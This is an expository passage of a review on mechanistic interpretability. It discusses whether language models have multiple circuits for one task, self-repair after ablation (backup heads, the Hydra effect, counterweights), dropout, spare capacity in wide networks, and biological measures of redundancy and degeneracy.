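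The argument has a gap just before this step. The counting shows that some cell contains many circuits, but not that this cell is the one with the right answers. Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but both may be far from the full network, so Chen and colleagues have to assume that the circuits are close to it.

The assumption that each edge makes a fixed contribution is also doubtful for circuits like these. It is reasonable for small changes to an intact network, but keeping only 4% of the edges is a drastic change. An edge's contribution to a path depends entirely on whether the path's other edges are present.

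The proof uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has 156 removable parts, with 12 heads and one MLP block in each of 12 layers. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 26 of them. If each of the D recorded numbers has ten cells, there are 10ᴰ cells in total, so the guarantee no longer holds once the test records 30 numbers, because the cells then outnumber the choices. The graph in the experiments has far more edges, so the guarantee would hold for longer tests there. But the number of cells, K, grows exponentially with the number of prompts, so the guarantee always fails if the test is long enough.

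The experiments show that different sets of edges can pass the same test, and the argument makes this plausible. It also suggests that these sets need not be different mechanisms, since they may just add up to the same score, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both add up to 5.

### Different circuits for common and rare words

Makou and colleagues varied the inputs instead of penalising overlap. In their copying task, the model should continue a sequence like A B C D … A B C with D. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. All the words in a prompt were about equally common in the model's training data, but some groups of prompts used more common words than others. The researchers matched the groups for word length, so the task stayed the same and only word frequency differed.

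The experiment had five conditions: four word-frequency bands and a control that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, greedily deletes each edge whose removal barely changes the model's output probabilities. It deletes an edge by replacing its value with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words take the place of the repeated ones, rather than setting it to zero.

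In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than circuits for common ones, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. These differences made the circuits look specialised, but the difference in overlap was small. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average overlap was 38.5% for two circuits from the same band and 36.6% for two from different bands. Repeating the search with new words from the same band changed the circuit nearly as much as moving to another band did.

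If the circuits carried out different computations for common and rare words, each should do much better on its own band than on the others. Makou and colleagues started with the universal core, the edges found in all five conditions, and added the edges they classed as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by an average of 0.733 on the others, where 1 would be a rise from zero to perfect accuracy. They call the ratio of the two, here 97%, transfer efficiency. It was 81% in the smallest model and above 92% in the rest. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

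In every model, the gain from the added edges on the circuit's own band equals the gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Yet Makou and colleagues also report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The added edges therefore seem to include everything in a band's circuit outside the universal core. If so, the result still shows that whole circuits transfer well between bands, but it is little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

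The universal core performed poorly in large models, reaching 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A looser core, containing the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. So there was a common circuit, but a researcher who counted only edges found by every search would have missed it. The universal core did contain the heads one would expect for copying, including, in the largest model, all 25 heads that attended from the end of the prompt to the word to be copied.

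The scoring method can hide much of this variation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected. Source-level evaluation, which is common in circuit research, keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Two circuits with different wiring can therefore become nearly identical at source level. In the largest model, the universal core's accuracy was 0.85 higher at source level than at edge level. A and B in GPT-2 small share so many components that they might also look far less different at source level.

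Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests with another 75 circuits, for choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject. Edges again transferred well between bands, with 94% to 99% efficiency, and the looser core again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits this time, so that pattern was probably specific to the copying task.

To check whether these tests can detect two mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, switching off attention heads in the later layers damaged only the copying, and switching off the MLP blocks there damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts of the model.

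The tests found the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, and circuits for different rules by 21%. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

### Many mechanisms, or many descriptions of one?

The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu, but interpret their circuits in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues infer that the model has many mechanisms for one task, while Makou and colleagues infer that the search returns many descriptions of one computation. On Chen and colleagues' account, the mechanisms are all active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads that Wang and colleagues saw take over after damage.

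The interpretations imply different effects of removing one circuit. If A and B are parallel mechanisms, B should still work without A. When Chen and colleagues removed A's edges, the network got 46.2% of the sentences right, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained. When they removed B's edges, leaving 1,062 of A's 1,158, it got 45.8%. Either the 96 shared edges do something essential, or the other remaining edges mask the effect of what is left of the surviving circuit. In both cases, the network lacks two mechanisms that can each do the task when the other fails.

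Chen and colleagues count these low scores in their circuits' favour, because the scores show that each circuit is necessary as well as sufficient. But necessity counts against the claim of parallel mechanisms. In Wang and colleagues' imagined network with twin circuits, neither twin is necessary, because the other can still do the task. The search also penalises circuits whose removal leaves the task intact, so it would be poorly suited to finding two fully independent circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, if they existed.

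The removals from the three-edge path point the same way:

| Edges removed from the full network | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

The top two rows are the evidence that no edge is indispensable. The third is much harder to reconcile with many parallel mechanisms. If the network had many alternative circuits, at least one should survive the loss of two edges out of 32,500. Instead, accuracy falls well below the 50% that guessing would give, and the network ranks the wrong name higher in more than two thirds of the sentences.

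The third row is puzzling because the three edges form one chain. Removing any one of them breaks the chain, so removing a second should make little further difference to that path. The additional damage presumably comes from other routes that use the same edges. For instance, removing the edge into the first MLP block affects everything that reads from that block. Whatever the explanation, the network as a whole seems to rely on something that includes these edges.

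There is also no direct evidence that A and B are both active in normal operation. Chen and colleagues ran each circuit with about 96% of the network's edges set to zero. This shows that each circuit can produce the right answers on its own, but not whether it does so when the rest of the network is running.

Makou and colleagues have not established the "one mechanism" of their title. Their test is designed to detect mechanisms that serve different words. A model with two parallel copying mechanisms that both work for every word would pass it with perfect transfer, and different searches might find different ones. The positive control doesn't show that the test can detect such parallel mechanisms, because the control's two rules applied to different prompts.

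They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped value at least 94% of the time at the layer where the swap worked best, which was always late in the network. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, in which case the swap shows little about how the model found it.

Makou and colleagues distinguish between unstable searches, several minimal circuits for one function, and a model that really has several independent pathways. They acknowledge that their evidence directly supports the first two but is only consistent with the third, which would take targeted removal of several circuits to establish. The removals from GPT-2 small come closer to that test than anything in their study, and the results count against independent pathways, at least for IOI.

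So both studies show that a language model has many edge lists for one task, but not that it has many mechanisms. Someone who publishes one of those lists as *the* circuit is still claiming too much.

### How the test affects the overlap

Some of the disagreement between circuits comes from what researchers ask of them. Chen and colleagues tried three other search methods on IOI. For EAP, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once, they changed only the names in the sentences. The circuits still came out different, though they did the task relatively poorly. For ACDC they changed the order in which the search visits the heads within a layer, and for a method called Edge Pruning they changed the random starting point. With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the share of edges common to all runs varied a great deal with the settings:

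| Method | Value on removed edges | What the circuit has to match | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Common share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | zero | all output probabilities | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC | from another input | all output probabilities | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning | from another input | the correct answer | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge Pruning | from another input | all output probabilities | 226 | 787 | 29% |

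In the Edge Pruning experiments, circuits that only had to give the correct answer could be very different, and the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.064. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 0.340. For the Python task, it rose from 0.109 to 0.344.

Chen and colleagues regard the stability suggested by the higher figures as misleading, because they think matching all the probabilities forces the search to keep edges that have nothing to do with the task. That may be true of some edges. But a circuit that only has to rank one name above another can do so by any method, including a crude count of names, whereas a circuit that has to reproduce the whole output has less room to differ from the model. Similarly, measuring the total in the hypothetical four-component network left only one circuit. Here the stricter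 standard rules out some circuits but still leaves more than one, since even an overlap of 0.340 means that about two thirds of the combined edges are unshared.

Zero ablation seems to matter about as much. With ACDC, switching from another input's values to zeros reduced the common share from 29% to 4% and made the circuits about six times larger. Zeros are a reasonable choice for Chen and colleagues, who want circuits that can do the task alone. A value from another sentence still carries a good deal of information, such as the grammar, so a circuit that relies on such values isn't really working alone.

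But components never receive all those zeros in normal operation. Gradient descent chooses a thousand edges out of 32,500 to give the right answers under these abnormal conditions, which is a kind of training. The search may build a small working network out of GPT-2 small's parts rather than find one that was already in use. The head in the three-edge circuit, which receives no queries or keys, looks like something the search built. It would help to run the same search on a network with random weights, because complex alignment maps did so well on untrained models.

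When Makou and colleagues evaluated their copying circuits with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, accuracy fell to near chance in the models with at least 410 million parameters. A circuit that explains the model well under one test can fail the other, so searches based on the two tests may not identify the same thing.

However, low overlap does not depend on zero ablation. Edge Pruning used values from other inputs instead of zeros and still produced circuits with an overlap of 0.064. Some of the more surprising circuits might depend on zero ablation.

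An experiment by Yavuz shows that setting neurons to zero can mislead even in a small test. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions also did almost nothing, because those values hardly changed from one question to the next. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and removing it did damage that had no visible connection to any particular capital.

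### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz was responding to a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata published an essay on 15 October 2026 arguing that neural networks seem opaque largely because of bad tools. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

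In one of the essay's examples, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already given some reason to look for circuits among single neurons. It found that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are trained separately to re-express a model's activations as more interpretable features. But a neuron with a clear meaning may be one of many that could do the same job. Yavuz wanted to know whether a group like Goodfire's needs all its members and whether a different group would have the same effect.

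The experiments used new groups of neurons in three smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each question had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model first has to identify the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases across the three models, the model then preferred the answer to the first step, such as "Simba", to the answer to the full question. This never happened with random neurons.

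Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. Flipping the answer rarely required all twelve neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in the Qwen model, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. For other questions, a single neuron was sometimes enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each flipped the answer.

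Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the gap between the model's scores for the two answers before any intervention. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. The finding was exploratory, and Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results.

Simple addition could explain much of the pattern, since summing the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets fairly well. Suppose that each of four neurons reduces the margin by 2. If the margin is 3, any two of them flip the answer, so the group contains two pairs with no neuron in common that each flip it. If the margin is 7, it takes all four. Each neuron contributes the same amount in both cases, but the group looks redundant in the first and unique in the second. As with IOI, the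 apparent alternatives come from applying a yes-or-no test to a sum.

Changing the values in any of these subsets can change the answer, but that doesn't mean the subset is sufficient to produce the original one. A single mechanism can have several separate sets of parts that each stop it from working when disrupted, just as cutting any link breaks a chain. Some of the effect in these experiments was disruption of this kind, because values from an unrelated question also reduced the margin, typically by 85% to 92%. The separate subsets therefore show that Goodfire's sort of demonstration doesn't pick out a unique group of neurons, but not that a model has two ways of working out who killed Simba's father.

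## Why would a trained network have more than one way to do a task?

There is little evidence that GPT-2 small uses several independent mechanisms to complete names while it is intact. But when researchers damage a network, parts that seemed unimportant often make up for some of the loss. This is one reason many people think redundancy is normal in large models. Whether they are right depends on what those parts were doing before the damage and how training produced them.

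### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found that ablating all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small did little damage, so they measured again which heads directly affected the output. They picked the eight with the most influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the repeated name. "Backup" therefore describes what the heads did after the ablation, although several were already active before it.

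McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the predicted word. Its total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation should also disrupt any later layers that use the missing output.

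Later layers were compensating for the loss. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18 by replacing its output with values from other prompts, attention in layer 20 added more to the predicted word's score than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the score, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

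Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text, including a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as a difference:

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete. It also varied so much between tokens that ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the correct word's score. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

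### Compensation without a backup

Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into word scores, it divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes, then:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

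Suppose the correct word has a score of 12, of which the head contributes 0.5, and that S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27. Normalisation has offset nearly half of the expected drop of 0.5, with no change in what any other component does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

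Self-repair can also occur when a later component normally counteracts an earlier one. Suppose an early component P adds 10 to a word's score and a later component N responds to P by subtracting 7, so that P's net effect on the final prediction is 3. If a researcher ablates P, N stops subtracting and the score falls by 3 instead of 10. Under the formula, this is 7 points of self-repair, even though no component has taken over P's job. If N always subtracts exactly what P adds, ablating P changes nothing because P never had any net effect.

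Rushing and Nanda found single neurons that behave like N. In over 40% of the cases they examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron, out of 11,008 in the last MLP block, offset at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For a head in the much smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

A network may also have something closer to a real second mechanism. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one that does it may also remove the signal that the job needs doing. Ablating that head leaves the signal in the residual stream, where a later head can respond to it. Rushing and Nanda connect this to what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the error in a draft answer held in the residual stream.

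The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit this account fairly well. They sit in later layers than the name movers, and they sometimes move names on more general text while the network is intact. They also start moving names on the name-completion task when a researcher gives them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda acknowledge evidence against the hypothesis as a general account. For example, induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, do not seem to be repaired.

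### A switch or a steady opposing force?

An ordinary ablation shows only how a component responds to one kind of damage, so these explanations are hard to tell apart. Two studies from 2026 went beyond this and reached rather different conclusions about the heads that compensate.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat them as dormant backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers lowered the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. To find such backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows.

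This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact network reached 67%. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depth, gave about 40%, so the response depends on which heads are missing, not just how badly the network is disturbed. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but kept the outputs of the heads they had found at their normal values, the margin fell sharply, which shows that the change in these heads produced much of the repair.

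They also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if a researcher measures only its activity, the output's sensitivity to it and the effect of ablating it alone. This is a serious limit on identifying circuits, because two networks could look the same on all these measures, component by component, while only one of them had a backup.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the compensating force is there all along. They asked four chat models whether statements were true, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. One or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons gradually, on a scale λ that runs from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information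 about which statement it is) to −1 (its value on the paired statement). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. Most contributions followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is gone, and γ is the slope of its response to the signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that write words about truth or falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted responses at λ = ½ and λ = −½, which were not used in the fit, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the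 law, and all seven were counterweights.

The two pictures can be hard to tell apart. Suppose that own = 2 and γ = −2. The component contributes 2 − 2 = 0 when the signal is normal and 2 when the signal is gone. Someone who tested only those two conditions would call it a dormant backup. Halving the signal would reveal the difference, because this component would contribute 1 while a switch with a low threshold would still contribute 0. The straight lines are therefore evidence against switches in most of the components that Ahmad and colleagues tested. However, three of the ten heads in the name-completion circuit did not fit this pattern, so the paper's claim that self-repair has one explanation is too strong.

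Whole layers often oppose each other in this way too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution made some layers, mostly early ones, write in the same direction as the missing vector, which looks like self-repair. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it cannot have produced the backup name movers there.

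Self-repair is thus weak evidence for a second circuit. When a component is removed, a later head that normally counteracts its output may stop doing so, but that head is part of the same mechanism as the component. To establish a second way of doing the task, an experiment has to show that a later head does the removed component's job and doesn't just stop counteracting it.

### What training might have to do with it

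The backup name movers may exist because they are useful for other tasks. Wang and colleagues remark that training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant modules, but that researchers are more likely to find redundancy when they study a narrow slice of what a model does. Training on name-completion sentences alone would be unlikely to preserve a head that contributes nothing to them. If the same head moves names in other kinds of text, training could preserve it for that use, and it could also stand in for a name mover, so no dedicated backup is required.

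Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. But Chinchilla's developers trained it without dropout and it still repaired itself, so dropout is not necessary, though it could have contributed in GPT-2. Opposition between neighbouring layers was missing only in the two model families whose designs include dropout, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason, but the families differ in other ways too. A proper test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout, which none of these studies did.

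McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks a component, so networks benefit from being able to work without it. They call this "natural dropout".

Another possibility is that training does not select between mechanisms that work equally well. In the earlier example, y = (a + b)x and the right answer is always 5x, so every pair of weights that adds up to 5 has the same loss, the error that training reduces. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much the adjustment reduces the loss. Here that is always the same for a and b, so the difference between them never changes. If they start at 0.1 and 0.3, they end at 2.4 and 2.6. Training strengthens both paths because both reduce the loss, and it stops changing them once the sum is 5.

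Neither path produces 5x alone, but either is enough if a researcher tests only whether the output is at least 2x. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which is common in training, would favour the even split further, since 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5 while 5² = 25. Real networks may behave differently. If each path were a chain of three or more weights multiplied together, the path that started stronger would grow faster than the other, and training could end with essentially one path. The experiments on backup heads all used networks that had already been trained, so they can't show whether name movers and backups developed together.

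### Spare capacity

Researchers have tested spare capacity more directly by making networks wider. Méloux and colleagues found more valid explanations for wider perceptrons, but counting copies of the same information would be a better test of redundancy.

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied redundancy in image classifiers in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. When the last hidden layer was wide enough, its neurons split into groups that carried identical information and differed only by independent noise. Above a critical width, the number of groups grew in proportion to the width. This is redundancy in the strict biological sense, with many copies of the same thing. It appeared only when the networks also made no errors on their training data and were trained with regularisation (measures against overfitting).

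In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) measured functional degeneracy, which means that many changes to a network's weights hardly affect what it computes. Degeneracy has a different meaning in biology. They generated data with a "teacher" network that had ten hidden neurons, then trained "student" networks with between 3 and 20 hidden neurons to reproduce the teacher's answers. Students with more than ten had more neurons than the task required.

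To measure degeneracy, they start from the behavioural loss, which compares an altered network with the trained one:

L = (1/2n) × Σ ‖altered output − trained output‖², summed over n inputs

Changing the weights in some directions raises L steeply, while changing them in others barely affects it. Each direction is a combination of many weights. Matveev and colleagues rank the directions by steepness, set all the weights to zero, and restore their trained values along only the k steepest directions. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k that brings performance back to a chosen level.

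Each additional hidden neuron adds 21 parameters to a student. It raised the recovery rank by an average of 10.8 directions up to the teacher's width but by only 1.7 beyond it, so most of what the extra neurons added was slack. At very strict performance levels, the rank kept growing because many directions with small effects began to matter.

On handwritten digits, by contrast, the rank rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, even though accuracy hardly improved, from 96.7% with 64 neurons in each hidden layer to 96.9% with 160. Matveev and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the wider networks were still using their additional capacity. They trained only one network at each width, but the result is a reason not to assume that extra width always goes unused.

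They also tried pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network without changing the rest. Two of their methods deleted single weights and one deleted whole neurons. With all three, wider students had to keep more parameters, even beyond the teacher's width, where the recovery rank had nearly levelled off. The slack was evidently spread across combinations of weights, so few individual weights or neurons could be spared. When the researchers recalculated the output weights after each deletion, wider students no longer had to keep more parameters with the method that deleted neurons, but they still did with the other two.

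A circuit search resembles pruning without this recalculation, since it removes components without adjusting the rest. It can therefore miss redundancy that would become usable after a small adjustment. But functional degeneracy doesn't imply several mechanisms. In many networks, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it leaves every output unchanged, and the same neurons still do the same things.

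### Six neurons for one grammatical rule

After the word "an", the next word should begin with a vowel sound. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found a group of six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, spread over six layers, that promotes such words. They searched across ten million prompts for neurons that repeatedly influence predictions on the same prompts. Unlike the backup heads, this group matters while the model is undamaged. Removing all six neurons from the otherwise intact model drastically changed its predictions on most of 8,000 prompts ending in "an", so the rest of the network did not compensate for the loss.

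Within the group, however, there was plenty of redundancy. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets on 100 prompts and measured the divergence between the new and the original probabilities for the next word, where 0 means no change:

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| none | 4.56 |
| the strongest, in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06–0.07 |
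| layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| all but layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| all but layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |

The strongest neuron produces most of the effect on its own, yet removing it from the group changes the result very little. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, since the neurons contribute unequally to a common result and can partly replace one another. A search for the smallest circuit could return one of several pairs, depending on how much divergence it allows. These pairs would be poor examples of rival algorithms, because all the neurons seem to push the prediction the same way. Once words beginning with a vowel have nearly all the probability, more neurons can add little, which may be why the last four appear unnecessary.

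The result is limited because the researchers had switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the six layers, leaving the subsets with less support than in the intact model, and had chosen prompts on which the whole group was known to matter. Still, redundancy evidently varies within a large model. In a seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

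As with the six neurons, when parts can replace one another, removing any one does little damage and removing all of them does a lot, so the joint damage exceeds the sum of the individual damages. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the reverse in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the activity of genes in cells. The effect of removing two features from the same biological pathway was 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and for three features it was 0.59 times the sum. The paper calls this redundancy, but one would also expect it if the features acted in sequence, because removing any one of them would already do most of the damage.

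### Benefit or by-product?

Redundancy can help an animal survive an injury, but a language model doesn't lose attention heads in normal use. McGrath and colleagues point out that protection against such damage looks like a waste of parameters. If redundancy helps a network, it probably helps in some other way.

The best case that redundancy helps a network comes from the wide image classifiers. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) revisits the experiments on groups of identical neurons and attributes the rise in accuracy with width to averaging over more copies. Independent noise partly cancels in an average, so each copy improves the prediction a little, even though the network could do the task without any one of them.

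Counterweights may be useful for a different reason. Wang and colleagues speculate that heads which lower the score of the correct name help GPT-2 small hedge, because training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several possible interpretations of a word and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. In support, they found that a layer cancels some directions almost completely and reinforces others, but they did not test what the directions mean. On either account, counterweights are useful in the intact network, and self-repair is a side effect that appears when researchers remove what the counterweights oppose.

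Self-repair therefore seems more likely to be a by-product. Normalisation wasn't designed for it, and backup heads have other functions. The direct test would be to train a network with a penalty on compensation, so that later components could not make up for ablated ones, and compare it with an ordinary network. If the penalised network did worse even when undamaged, the compensating parts must have been contributing something in normal use. If it performed as well but learned more slowly or less reliably, that would favour natural dropout. If the two networks differed only under ablation, self-repair would have had no benefit for the network.

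## What does redundancy in brains show about explaining networks?

Brains are the usual precedent for the view that a large network has several ways to do one task, but neuroscientists have found more than one kind of redundancy, and not all of the evidence applies to artificial networks. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025) mentions people who live normally without large parts of the brain and discover only by accident that those parts are missing. Such cases may make it seem unremarkable that a language model has several circuits for one task.

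### Copies and substitutes

Biologists distinguish redundancy in the strict sense, where parts are copies of each other, from degeneracy, where structurally different parts can substitute for each other. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) argued that degeneracy occurs at every level of life, from genes to populations, and that natural selection both requires it and inevitably produces it. In the genetic code, a standard example, the RNA triplets UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all stand for the amino acid serine, so a mutation in the last letter leaves the protein unchanged.

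Identical neurons and different neurons that do the same job behave differently when conditions change. A drug that blocks one of two identical neurons will also block the other, but a neuron that does the same job by different means may keep working. In ordinary conditions, the output may not show which kind of neurons are present. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, conclude that researchers can establish degeneracy, in which different parts do the same job, only by moving a system away from the conditions in which its parts gave the same result.

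Whether parts count as redundant or degenerate also depends on how finely one describes them. Paclet and Duprat discuss an example from an earlier review, a neuron with four inputs. If each input alone can make the neuron fire, the review calls the inputs redundant. If the inputs are weaker and unequal, so that only some combinations make the neuron fire, the review calls those combinations degenerate. Yet the two cases have the same input neurons and differ only in the strengths of their connections. The hypothetical network of A, B, C and D mixes the two cases, since A and B are copies, while C and D are a substitute that works only as a pair.

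### Measuring degeneracy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, proposed measures that compare what parts do to the output instead of how they are built. The measures use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O)

H(X) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a set of parts X. H(O) is the entropy of the output O, and H(X, O) is the joint entropy of X and O. If X and O are unrelated, H(X) and H(O) add up to H(X, O), so the mutual information is zero.

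Mutual information doesn't show which of the two affects the other. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject random noise into the chosen parts and measure how much information about it reaches the output. A superscript P marks values found in this way. For a system X with n parts, the redundancy is:

R = Σ MIᴾ(single part; O) − MIᴾ(X; O), summed over the n parts

R is high when the parts carry much of the same information, because the sum then counts it repeatedly. The degeneracy is:

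D = Σ [average MIᴾ(group of k parts; O) − (k/n) × MIᴾ(X; O)], summed over k from 1 to n

If information grew in proportion to group size, a group of k of the n parts would carry k/n of the total. D is the sum, over all group sizes, of how much groups exceed that share.

A system of three switches and some lamps shows how the measures work. Flipping a switch at random injects one bit of noise, and the table gives the number of bits that reach the lamps.

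| Wiring | One switch | Two switches | All three | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lamps, one for each switch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One lamp, which every switch toggles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two lamps, with one switch for each and a third that toggles both | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If each switch has its own lamp, the switches' effects don't overlap. If they all share a single lamp, they are copies of one another. With two lamps, each switch does something different, but any two can produce every pattern of light, so any one switch can be removed even though none is a copy of another.

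D is the same for the last two systems, so telling copies from substitutes requires comparing D with R. Under this formula, exact copies always have a D of half their R, although Paclet and Duprat say that a fully redundant system has a low D. In the two-lamp system, D equals R.

Nobody could calculate these quantities for a whole language model. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, point out that 100 on–off units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, too many to sample. In their networks of ten units, cutting connections paradoxically raised degeneracy, apparently because isolated units never changed and the measure counted their inactivity as robustness. The anomaly disappeared when every unit occasionally changed state at random. The measure might be practical for groups as small as the 12 neurons that Yavuz tested exhaustively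 in language models, with a simple enough output.

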